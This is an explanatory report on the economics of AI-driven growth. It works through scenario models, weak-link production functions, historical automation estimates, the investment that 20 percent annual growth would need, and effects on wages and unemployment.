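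The model has no advanced robots, and AI affects only cognitive occupations. These include management, professional, sales and office jobs, and employ 62 percent of US workers. Workers who lose cognitive jobs take time to find others, many of them in occupations such as construction or transport. Wages in cognitive work adjust slowly, closing half the gap to their new level each year. Firms can get more capital only by paying more for it. The capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in what owners earn from renting it out. Without AI, the economy grows by 2 percent a year. AI also speeds up research, though this adds very little by 2030.

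The scenarios differ in how far AI's abilities and use advance, and in how disruptive that is for workers.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumptions for 2030** | | | |
| Tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people or firms use it there | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where they use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
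| Share of uses that are automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Results at the start of 2030** | | | |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year (log) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| TFP growth over the past year | 1.2% | 2.3% | 7.3% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

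Hulten's theorem is still quite accurate for the substantial scenario. It gives 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, where 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57 (a 57 percent gain), and the exact model gives 0.029. GDP rises by much more than 3 percent because firms also add capital, ending up with 14 percent more than they would have without AI.

The extreme scenario comes closest to 20 percent growth but still falls short, with log growth of 15.4 percent, or 16.6 percent in ordinary terms. Slightly less than half of that growth comes from TFP, and most of the rest from extra capital. Workers' total pay is about what it would have been without AI, because their share of income falls by a quarter while total income rises by a third. Pay per worker in cognitive jobs is 11.5 percent lower than it would have been, and 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. Pay in other occupations is 34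 percent higher.

These results depend a good deal on how easily firms can get more capital. If the capital stock grows by only 1 percent for each 1 percent rise in its rental price, GDP in the extreme scenario is 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent, and average wages are 9 percent lower than without AI. With unlimited capital at today's return, GDP is 43 percent above the no-AI path. The speed of wage adjustment matters less for GDP, but it affects unemployment. If wages for cognitive work adjust at once, they fall by 42 percent and overall unemployment stays at 3.1 percent. If wages are very rigid, unemployment reaches 15.2 percent.

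Eighteen economists reviewed a draft of Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, and the paper lists criticisms that remain open. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was more a thought experiment than a scenario. Others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data. Some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. This objection is serious because many of the model's results depend on workers moving out of cognitive jobs. More than one reviewer thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress. If they are right, growth could be higher.

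Reviewers also pointed out that the model doesn't follow individual workers, so it captures only roughly what people lose with their jobs. Several wanted the paper to be clearer that it leaves out the demand created by data-centre construction. Nolan raises the related problem that the model calculates how much the economy could produce, but not whether anyone would buy it. Mass unemployment would normally reduce spending, and at 11.9 percent unemployment the reduction could be large.

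### What 20 percent would take

Korinek and colleagues don't work out what 20 percent growth would need, but their simplified equation for output allows a rough estimate. The calculation that follows isn't in their paper. It uses the values of the extreme scenario and assumes that firms can get all the capital they want at today's return:

extra output ≈ work newly done with AI × (gain + automated share − ½ × automated share × gain)

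The gain is 0.8, the logarithm of a 123 percent increase in productivity. The automated share, 0.9, appears as its own term because automation raises output even when the machine is no cheaper than the worker. Firms add a machine, and the worker can do something else. The last term is a deduction for complementarity. As automated work gets cheaper, buyers spend less on it in total, so less capital goes into it.

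The bracket comes to 0.8 + 0.9 − 0.36 = 1.34, so output rises by about 1.34 percent if AI takes on another 1 percent of the work people did before AI. Growth of 20 percent is 18.2 log points, and the economy would supply 2 of them without AI. To supply the remaining 16.2, AI would have to take on about 16.2 / 1.34 = 12.1 percent of the pre-AI work each year.

To sustain 20 percent annual growth, AI would have to take on about 12 percent of all labour tasks each year, automating 11 percent and helping people with the other 1 percent. That is more than eight times all the work it had taken on by mid-2026. At that pace, AI would run out of tasks to take on in about eight years, or in about five if it could do only cognitive work.

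The less extreme scenarios need a faster takeover, because each task that AI takes on adds less output.

| Values used | Extra output per 1% of tasks | Tasks needed each year | How long cognitive work lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest scenario | 0.48% | 34% | 1.8 years |
| Substantial scenario | 0.84% | 19% | 3.2 years |
| Extreme scenario | 1.34% | 12% | 5.0 years |
| Extreme, with the paper's rising price of capital | 1.15% | 14% | 4.3 years |

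The estimate becomes unreliable once AI does a large share of the work, because it treats every 1 percent of tasks as equally valuable, while in the exact model later automation counts for more. Automating another 1 percent of tasks frees enough workers to put about 1 percent more on each remaining task when people still do nearly everything, and about 2 percent more when they do only half the work. Under the exact formula, again with capital at today's return, AI would have to take over nearly 13 percent of tasks a year at the start, 9 percent when it does 30 percent of the work and 6 percent when it does half. Cognitive work left to automate would then last nearly eight years instead of five. For it to last ten years, AI would have to make the work about ten times as productive, instead of a little over twice.

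But the exact formula overstates growth in another way, because it assumes that displaced workers find new jobs immediately. At 12 percent a year, employment in construction, repair, transport and other non-cognitive occupations would have to grow by about 11 percent a year to absorb these workers. Without slow hiring and scarcer capital, the extreme scenario's assumptions would put GDP 58 percent above the no-AI path by 2030. In the paper's full simulation, which includes both, GDP is 32 percent above that path.

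The size of the gain is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms normally automate a task when machines and workers cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The benefit comes later, because machines then improve faster than people do, historically by at least 5 percentage points a year. If AI took over tasks at that break-even point, it would have to take over 18 percent of them a year under the simplified equation, and all of the extra growth would have to come from investment.

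### How long the pace could last

In the extreme scenario, AI does reach the required pace, but only briefly. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI's reach and its use both follow logistic curves, which rise slowly at first, then faster, then level off at a ceiling. The ceiling on reach is all cognitive work, and the ceiling on use is every instance of that work. The paper's projections stop at the start of 2030, largely because robots could alter the results after that. The table extends both curves to 2035.

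| Year | Share of all work done with AI at the start | Added during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.6% | 4.9 points |
| 2028 | 7.5% | 9.6 points |
| 2029 | 17.0% | 13.0 points |
| 2030 | 30.0% | 12.4 points |
| 2031 | 42.4% | 9.0 points |
| 2032 | 51.4% | 5.4 points |
| 2033 | 56.8% | 2.9 points |
| 2034 | 59.6% | 1.4 points |
| 2035 | 61.1% | 0.7 points |

The growth rate of 15.4 percent is for 2029, the steepest year on the curve, and should not be read as a new normal rate. Growth in the extreme scenario averages about 7 percent a year over the six years from 2024. TFP growth follows a similar pattern in the MIT Stone Center's figures, averaging 2.1 points a year over the six years but reaching 7.3 percent in the final year.

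Once AI does nearly all cognitive work, it can add to growth only by getting better at work it already does. If the gain per use keeps rising as fast as in the extreme scenario, this adds about 3 percentage points to annual growth by 2035, for a total of about 5 percent. Aghion and Bunel, whose estimate is much smaller, also argue that adopting AI raises the level of productivity, so growth from adoption stops once everyone has adopted it. They think AI could raise growth permanently only by helping to produce new ideas.

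The curves in the extreme scenario are also very steep by historical standards, with the use of AI on suitable tasks rising from 10 to 60 percent in three and a half years. Aghion and Bunel note that electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity, because factories first had to replace the central shafts that drove their machines and rearrange their work. AI may take less time, because software spreads faster than wiring and AI agents can help firms reorganise. Korinek and colleagues point out that people have taken up language models unusually quickly.

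Data from the next year or so should help tell the scenarios apart. On the paper's curves, AI would be doing about 2.2 percent of all work at the start of 2028 in the modest scenario and 7.5 percent in the extreme one. Surveys that measure only whether firms use AI could easily miss this difference, because it depends mostly on how much work AI does in firms that already use it.

For growth to stay at 20 percent after the automation of cognitive work slows, AI would have to start taking over large amounts of physical work by about 2031. Occupations outside cognitive work make up 38 percent of labour tasks. If AI took over 12 percent of all labour tasks each year, it would finish automating those occupations in a little over three years.

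## Why might a few tasks that AI cannot do hold back everything else?

Even if AI took over every desk job, people would still have to lay bricks, fix wiring and sit with patients at night. AI may also fall short on some desk work. Many economists who expect modest growth think these remaining tasks would limit the whole economy, however cheap everything else became.

Tasks that hold back everything else are called weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) illustrates the idea with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather made its rubber seals brittle. Better engines wouldn't have prevented this. Similarly, a hospital can't treat many more patients without more nurses, even if AI reads every scan in a second.

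### The production function

Models of weak links usually use a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, a formula for how much an economy produces from given amounts of each task. With two groups of tasks it is:

Y = [a × A^((σ−1)/σ) + b × B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, A is the amount of work done on tasks that AI can do, and B is the amount done on all other tasks. The weights a and b set how important each group is. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one group can make up for less of the other.

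When σ is 0.5, both exponents become −1 and the formula works like the one for average speed on a journey. A driver who covers the first half of the route ten times as fast raises the average speed 1.8-fold. Covering that half instantly would only double it, because the second half takes as long as before. Total output has a limit of this kind whenever the elasticity is below 1. At 1 or above, unlimited output of one group makes total output unlimited.

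### How high output could go

Suppose AI makes a group of tasks free, and firms used to spend a share s of all their costs on them. The limit on output follows in three steps:

1. In a competitive economy, each group's term in the square brackets is proportional to its share of costs. With output set to 1 at the start, the terms are s and 1 − s.
2. The supply of the free tasks becomes unlimited. Because the exponent is negative, their term falls to zero, and output rises to (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ)).
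3. The workers and machines that used to do the free tasks can now move to the remaining ones, which get 1/(1 − s) times as much input as before. Output rises by that factor again, so the limit becomes (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ)).

The table shows how many times its starting level output could reach.

| Share of costs that becomes free | σ = 0.3, inputs stay | σ = 0.3, inputs move | σ = 0.5, inputs stay | σ = 0.5, inputs move | σ = 0.7, inputs stay | σ = 0.7, inputs move |
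|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.07 |
| 33% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 | 215 | 2,154 |

Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. If half of all tasks become free and their inputs can move to the remaining tasks, output can rise fourfold, enough for 7.6 years of 20 percent growth. If 90 percent become free, output can rise a hundredfold, enough for 25 years. If inputs can't move, output only doubles in the first case and rises tenfold in the second.

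The top row roughly matches software, which makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. Free and unlimited software would make the country only 1 to 7 percent richer.

Some published estimates are very low because they don't allow inputs to move to the tasks AI cannot do. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones calculates that replacing all cognitive labour, which he takes to be half of all inputs, would raise GDP by 19 percent, according to Conversable Economist. That figure matches the formula with an elasticity of 0.2 and inputs that don't move. If the displaced accountants and managers all found equally productive work in the remaining tasks, the same formula would give 138 percent. The actual gain would probably be between the two, since many of them would be less productive in jobs such as electrical work.

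A decade of 20 percent growth multiplies output by 6.2. Suppose cognitive work is half of all costs, and labor and capital can move to the remaining tasks. Making cognitive work free would then raise output that much only if the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and other work were at least 0.62. If cognitive work is a third of all costs, the elasticity would have to be at least 0.78. These thresholds are somewhat too strict because they leave out any improvement in the remaining tasks and any growth in the total stock of capital.

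### What automation has done since 1950

The formula gives a limit but doesn't show how soon the economy would approach it. To study the timing, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look at how automation has affected US growth so far. Their March 2026 version covers private business from 1950 to 2023, farming over nearly the same period, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. In their model, either a person or a machine does each task, whichever is cheaper, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3.

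By their estimate, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year, machines replaced people in 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. Machines also improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. The January version, cited in the previous section, put this gap at 5 points or more.

Total factor productivity (TFP) in private business grew by 1.2 percent a year over the period. According to the model, none of that growth came from people getting better at particular tasks or from other sources unrelated to machines. The official figures already exclude the effect of more schooling, which makes this result less surprising. Jones and Tonetti doubt that a graduate today, without a computer, is much better at inverting a matrix than a graduate was in 1950.

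They then estimate that if firms had given machines no new tasks after 1950, while the machines kept improving at the actual rate, TFP growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Machine-made output would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements to the machines would have added almost nothing. The January version put the loss at "essentially all" of TFP growth.

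The loss falls to 57 percent at an elasticity of 0.1 and rises to 134 percent at 0.5. A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have fallen. In the industries studied from 1987, the loss ranges from 20 percent in computers to 57 percent in motor vehicles. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of the pair's February talk, attributes "around half" of past growth to automation.

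All of this depends on knowing which tasks machines did in each decade, and no statistical agency collects that information. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each sector and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. They call this a "heroic measurement", and in January they described it as the key "weak link" in their results.

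Relying on ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate is a serious weakness. If the true rate was half that estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. Sources other than automation could then explain 1.1 of the 1.2 points of annual growth in total factor productivity.

### What the simulation predicts

Jones and Tonetti extend the model into the future by adding research. New ideas make machines better, so firms automate more tasks. Output rises, which pays for more research and so more ideas. In their slow version, machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business. In the fast version, all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, which improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

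The numbers have changed with each version. The May figures come from slides for a talk by Jones, also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, and the January figure for 2080 comes from slides from February.

| | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow version: income per person above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Slow version: above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Slow version: above trend in 2080 | 55% | 35% | 38% |
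| Fast version: growth in 2030 | none given | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Fast version: growth in 2040 | none given | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Each version of the model has three possible long-run paths, which depend on what happens to the last few tasks:

- **Full automation.** Machines eventually do everything. Capital's share of income rises to 100 percent, growth explodes, and income becomes infinite at a definite date. In practice this means that the model stops working around then.
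- **Incomplete automation.** People always do 3 percent of tasks. Growth speeds up for a long time, then falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve at those tasks.
- **Baseline.** The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Capital's share of income stays at about 37 percent, and growth may or may not explode.

In the slow version, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years, so economists couldn't tell from growth figures in the coming decades which path the economy was on.

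The baseline outcome depends on the strength of the feedback between ideas and automation, written Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth per person settles at Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ). Even the slow version of the model, with a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1 percent, eventually reaches growth of 19 percent a year, but growth rises extremely slowly and is only 2.5 percent by 2075. The long-run figure is also sensitive to the automation rate. By the paper's approximate formula, halving ChatGPT's automation rate lowers Φ to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent.

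In the fast version Φ is 2.06, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Even with feedback this strong, the explosion takes about 40 years because machines first have to take over nearly all the weak links. On the May figures, income per person rises about ninefold between 2040 and 2050, an average of more than 24 percent a year. This is the only simulated case with average growth above 20 percent within the next few decades. Its dates are probably too early because the simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.7 percent, about twice the actual rate.

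### How fast machines would have to take over tasks

The same model can show what 20 percent growth would require, though Jones and Tonetti don't do this calculation. If labour's share of income is steady, output grows as follows:

growth of output = growth of workforce + improvement of people at their tasks + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)

The automation rate is the percentage of people's remaining tasks that machines take over each year. Growth of 20 percent is 18.2 log points. In the model, workforce growth contributes 1 point and people's improvement contributes 0.5, so automation has to contribute the other 16.7. The last column assumes that machines take over cognitive work first, and that this work makes up 62 percent of what people do now.

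| Elasticity | Automation rate needed | Human tasks taken over in ten years | How long cognitive work lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13.4% | 74% | 7 years |
| 0.3 | 11.7% | 69% | 8 years |
| 0.5 | 8.4% | 57% | 12 years |
| 0.7 | 5.0% | 39% | 19 years |

At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, automation would have to be about seven times as fast as it has been since 1950, and nearly three times as fast as in the computer industry. Existing machines, such as lorries and steel mills, would also have to improve or multiply fast enough to keep labour's share steady. The earlier limits on output are much tighter because they were calculated with those machines held fixed.

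### Evidence on the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Economists have instead estimated how easily firms replace labour with capital. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many such studies that favours 0.3, and two newer papers that estimate 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. These estimates include the effect of firms giving tasks to machines when wages rise. The elasticity between tasks should therefore be lower, and Jones and Tonetti treat the estimates as upper limits.

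Computers provide separate evidence. Their share of US business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even as computing power became far more plentiful. With an elasticity of substitution above 1, the share should have risen. But the data were released in 2024 and miss most of the boom in AI data centres, where spending has risen much faster than GDP.

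People who expect AI to substitute for nearly everything use much higher elasticities. *Comment on Barnett 2025* discusses an estimate by Matthew Barnett that about 34 percent of tasks can be done remotely. If AI increased the remote workforce a thousandfold, output would rise 300-fold with an elasticity of 10, but only 1.5- to 3-fold with an elasticity of 0.5. Barnett bases the higher elasticity on how quickly work moved online during the Covid pandemic. That seems a poor guide, because people were doing the same tasks in a different way, which doesn't show that more remote work can make up for a shortage of in-person work such as plumbing.

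An elasticity between 0.2 and 0.5 fits the available evidence best. In the slow version of the model, even an elasticity of 0.5 would take more than a century to make growth explode, though it would raise Φ to about 1.3 by the paper's approximate formula. In the short run, the rate of automation matters more than the elasticity.

### Does past automation predict general AI?

The simplest objection to Jones and Tonetti is that their historical data, which end between 2017 and 2023, cover a period with almost no AI. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists could have built the same model ten years ago. Unlike a combine harvester, which can't learn to do payroll, a general AI system might learn the next task without anyone inventing a new machine for it.

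Coey suggests several changes to the model. One is to let companies direct research at whatever is holding back output, which they would have a strong reason to do. The model currently assumes that a new idea improves machines at every task according to a fixed pattern. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model where machines learn from data. When tasks are complements, capital flows towards the tasks with the least data, and automation keeps spreading. Coey also proposes treating AI systems as digital workers that companies can add by investing, which would remove the limit on labour wherever those workers were good enough.

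These changes could turn slow growth into fast growth, but only if they raised the automation rate from 1.7 percent a year to the 8 to 13 percent in the table. Coey doesn't estimate how much they would raise it. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a similar result from a model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth explodes despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

### Working around the bottleneck

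Firms can also change how they use the people they still need. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, where AI can do several consecutive steps as a chain. Handing work back and forth between people and AI takes time, so a firm may let AI do a step that a person would do better if this joins two chains. A small improvement in AI can then produce a large gain because it removes a series of handovers.

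This kind of reorganisation would make tasks easier to replace. If it raised the effective elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5, the automation rate needed for 20 percent growth would fall from 11.7 to 8.4 percent, still about five times the historical rate.

AI could also help people with the remaining tasks, for example by guiding an electrician through an unfamiliar building. Coey notes that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves this out because it assumes a person or a machine does each task alone. If people improved at their remaining tasks by 5 percent a year instead of 0.5, the automation rate needed for 20 percent growth would fall from 11.7 to 8.6 percent. Without any further automation, people would have to improve by about 19 percent a year.

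### Could robots do the remaining work?

Physical work is probably the largest bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep comforting dementia patients at night, rewiring old buildings and running kindergarten classes for at least several decades. Evolution has made people very good at moving, seeing and handling objects, but these skills are unusually hard to build into machines. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox.

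*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) illustrates how long the delay could be. In its example, a physical task needs ten million times as much computing as a cognitive one, and the supply of computing grows by 22 percent a year. AI takes over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task after 92. But the supply of AI computing has recently grown far faster than that. If it tripled every year, AI could take over the physical task after 17 years, provided that the necessary robots were also available.

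Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts a much shorter wait, with general-purpose robots matching typical workers around 2030 and growth reaching at least 30 percent by 2040. On this view, the elasticity between tasks no longer matters much once none of the weak links needs a person, though limits such as energy remain.

Full automation leads to explosive growth in Jones and Tonetti's own model, so the disagreement is about when full automation will happen. The evidence for 2030 is fairly thin. Bayesian Investor relies partly on how quickly AI has improved at long computer tasks, and assumes that physical skills will follow the same trend. Jones points instead to self-driving cars, which have taken more than 20 years to develop since a famous robot race in 2005.

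At an elasticity of 0.3, robots would have to start taking over physical work within about eight years for 20 percent growth to last a decade. At 0.5, automating cognitive work alone would be enough. If robots came ten years after there was no cognitive work left to automate, the economy could still grow very fast for several years, then slow down for a long time while robots took over physical work.

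## How much investment would 20 percent growth take if machines replaced all labour?

Under full automation, machines could do every task in production for less than human wages. Human labour would no longer be a bottleneck, but machines would still cost money to build, so growth would depend mainly on the share of output invested in them.

### Output in step with capital

A taxi firm with ten drivers and ten cars gains almost nothing from an eleventh car. Across a whole economy the effect is milder, but extra capital still adds less and less if the number of workers stays the same. With a labour share of 60 percent, and no change in workers or technology, doubling all machines and buildings would raise output by only 32 percent (2^0.4 = 1.32). Growth of 20 percent a year multiplies output by 6.2 in ten years, and a country that relied on investment alone to achieve this would have to expand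 its capital stock about 95-fold (6.2^2.5).

If the cars drive themselves, the eleventh car adds a tenth to the firm's output, and so does the twelfth. When machines can do all the work, twice as many machines produce twice as much:

output = A × capital

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of the theory, interpret A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If A never changes, the economy still grows forever, at a constant rate set by the share of output that people save and invest:

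growth = investment share × A − depreciation

Rich countries today need steadily improving technology as well as investment to sustain growth. Under full automation, investment alone can sustain it. Labour's share of income falls towards zero because the number of machines grows faster than the population.

### How much of its output the economy would invest

The same equation gives the investment that 20 percent growth requires. If output grows in step with capital, the capital stock has to grow by 20 percent a year. Firms also have to replace what wears out, or about 5 percent of the stock. Investment therefore has to equal 25 percent of the capital stock. In the US, the capital stock is worth roughly 3.5 years of output if it includes homes, roads and public buildings, so investment would take 3.5 × 25 = 87.5 percent of output. In general:

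investment share = (growth + depreciation) × capital-output ratio

For growth of 2 percent, the formula gives investment of 24.5 percent of GDP. American firms, households and governments together invest about 21 percent, including about 17 percent in private fixed investment, so the formula is roughly right for the present economy.

| Capital-output ratio | Investment needed for 20% growth | Growth if 17% is invested | Growth if 30% is invested | Growth if 50% is invested |
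|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 87.5% | −0.1% | 3.6% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 3.5% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 25% | 12% | 25% | 45% |
| 0.68 | 17% | 20% | 39% | 69% |

At a capital-to-output ratio of 3.5, full automation wouldn't produce fast growth unless people gave up most of what they now consume. Private investment takes 17 percent of output, which leaves about 83 percent for consumption and government, ignoring trade. Cutting that share to 12.5 percent would lower living standards by 85 percent, and even with 20 percent growth they would take more than ten years to recover. At a ratio of 2, living standards would fall by 40 percent and recover in less than three years. At a ratio of 1, the fall would be small enough that people would hardly notice it.

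### What could lower the ratio

Some kinds of capital wouldn't have to grow as fast as output. Homes make up a large part of today's capital, and robots don't need them. A factory that now runs one shift a day could run three if robots did all the work.

Faster wear would offset part of this gain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, assumes that AI computing equipment loses 30 percent of its value a year. It bases this on a supercomputer whose graphics chips failed after 2.8 years on average. If all capital wore out that fast, 20 percent growth at a capital-to-output ratio of 1 would require investing half of output instead of a quarter.

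The price of the machines probably matters most. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy where firms divide their capital between ordinary equipment and robots that do the work of people. They don't attach US numbers to it, but a rough calculation is possible. Suppose that an average worker now produces 175,000 dollars a year, that capital is worth 3.5 years of output, and that its owners receive 40 percent of income. Once robots do nearly all the work, firms get the most output by putting 40 percent of their capital into equipment and 60 percent into robots. The model then gives:

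capital-output ratio = 3.24 × (price of a machine worker ÷ $175,000)^0.6

A "machine worker" here means the equipment needed to do as much as one average employee. If a machine worker costs 200,000 dollars, the ratio stays at about 3.5. At 80,000 dollars the ratio is 2, and at 25,000 it is 1. A robot working at human speed around the clock would work about four times the hours of a full-time employee, so it could cost 100,000 dollars and still meet the price of 25,000 dollars per machine worker.

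Firms would start buying machine workers long before prices fell that far. In this model, a machine worker saves 105,000 dollars a year in wages, which makes it at least as good an investment as other equipment at any price up to about 920,000 dollars. But at that price the ratio would be 8.75, and 20 percent growth would require investment of more than twice the economy's entire output. Full automation could therefore be profitable for years or decades before machines became cheap enough for 20 percent growth.

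Technology could close the gap. Trammell and Korinek argue that most inventions so far have made workers more productive, because labour was the scarce input and firms could always add capital. Once machines do all the work, the most profitable inventions are those that make machines cheaper or more productive, and these raise A. Growth then accelerates. An economy that invests 30 percent of its output at a capital-output ratio of 3.5 grows by 3.6 percent a year. If each unit of capital produces 5 percent more every year, growth rises to about 9 percent at once and reaches 20 percent after 17 years. If the improvement is 10 percent a year, growth reaches 20 percent after six years.

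### Does growth have to be exactly proportional?

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) objects that all this rests on the "knife-edge" assumption that doubling the capital stock doubles output. If output rises even slightly less than that, diminishing returns come back, and investment alone can't keep the economy growing.

That is true in the long run, but over ten years the size of the shortfall matters. Suppose an economy has capital equal to one year's output and invests 25 percent of its output. If doubling its capital raises output by 93 percent instead of 100, growth starts at 19 percent a year and is still about 17 percent after a decade. If doubling its capital raises output by only 74 percent, growth starts at 16 percent and falls to about 10 percent over the same period.

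Land and minerals are the most obvious reason for a shortfall, since nobody can build more of them. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5 percent and see no clear rise in it. If the share is exactly 5 percent, long-run growth in their model is 20 times the rate of technological progress, so progress of 1 percent a year would eventually bring growth of 20 percent a year.

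If the economy starts with a ratio of 3.5 and invests 17 percent of its output, the same equations give growth of just under 1 percent at first, and growth takes about 140 years to reach 10 percent. The long-run result is correct, but nearly useless for forecasting the next few decades unless investment rises or machines get much cheaper.

### Would people save enough?

Nobody sets the investment share directly. It depends on how people weigh spending now against having more later. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model this choice with a single household that stands for everyone. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do everything people can.) After full automation, the household's best plan makes the economy grow at this rate:

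growth = (A − impatience − depreciation) ÷ dislike of uneven consumption

Their values are 0.5 for A, 4 percent for impatience, 10 percent for depreciation and 2 for the last term. Growth is therefore (0.50 − 0.04 − 0.10) ÷ 2 = 0.18. This is a log rate, equivalent to 19.7 percent a year, or almost exactly 20 percent. An A of 0.5 means a capital-output ratio of 2, so the investment share is (0.18 + 0.10) × 2 = 56 percent. The household is willing to invest that much because capital earns 40 percent a year after depreciation.

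If the assumed ratio is 3.5 and everything else is unchanged, growth falls to 7.6 percent a year, although the household still invests about 60 percent of output. Growth falls to 12.7 percent if people dislike uneven consumption more strongly (3 instead of 2), because they are then less willing to give up consumption now for a much richer future.

Modelling the economy as a single household also leaves out who owns the machines. Trammell and Korinek cite evidence that people who live mostly on wages save less than people who live on income from capital. Automation shifts income towards capital owners, which could raise saving. But if retired people own most of the capital and are spending it down, saving could fall.

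Simulations from RAND, a US research organisation, give far lower growth. Annual GDP growth is on average 3.8 percentage points higher when AI can completely replace workers than when it only assists them. The median difference is 2.6 points.

### What happens to wages

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines take over harder tasks as computing improves. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Full automation takes 20 years in the baseline scenario and five in the aggressive one, a range taken from a 2023 forecast by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The 18 percent rate applies once the economy has settled after full automation, so it isn't an average over those 20 years.

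Automation raises wages at first, because people concentrate on fewer tasks and have more machines to work with. Later, there are too many people for the tasks that only people can do, so some go back to tasks that machines can also do. From then on, nobody earns more than it would cost to use a machine instead. With the capital available at the start of the simulation, this happens when machines can do 82 percent of tasks. In the aggressive scenario, wages collapse after about three years.

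The paper's starting values imply that wages fall by 64 percent, then stay flat while output keeps growing. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) gives a fall of about 85 percent for the baseline scenario, but that figure comes from a separate example with more capital and an elasticity of 0.2.

The collapse in wages may not be permanent. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves a long tail of difficult ones to people. Wages also collapse in that scenario, but they start growing again around the ninth year, once investment has made workers scarce relative to machines.

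Trammell and Korinek are less certain that wages would fall. If people and machines differ even slightly in what they do best, a huge supply of machines makes human work more valuable and wages rise quickly. Wages stagnate only if machines are perfect substitutes for people. Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse, because machines and people compete for the same land and minerals.

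### Investing before machines can do everything

Investors don't have to wait for full automation, and the prospect of it could start a boom years earlier. The Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE, simulates this build-up for the world economy. Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI describe it in *GATE* (2025). It links three processes:

- **Computing.** Investors buy chips or pay for research into better chips and software. Expanding quickly costs much more than expanding slowly, partly because a chip factory takes about two years to build.
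- **Automation.** AI systems trained with more computing power can do more tasks. By default, AI can do everything after training with 10^36.5 operations, adjusted for better software. That is about 11 powers of ten above the largest training run at the start of 2025.
- **Production.** AI workers, people and ordinary capital produce the world's output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6.

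The model then finds the mix of consumption and investment that gives households the greatest benefit over time.

With the default settings, growth reaches 23 percent a year in 2027 and, according to Cunningham, 30 percent by 2035. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth can exceed 20 percent when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. They had expected the remaining tasks to hold the economy back more.

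The weak-link formula helps explain the result. At an elasticity of 0.6, making 30 percent of tasks free raises output about 2.5-fold if workers move to the other tasks and ordinary capital keeps up. That is enough for five years of 20 percent growth. To sustain that rate for ten years, AI would have to keep taking over new tasks.

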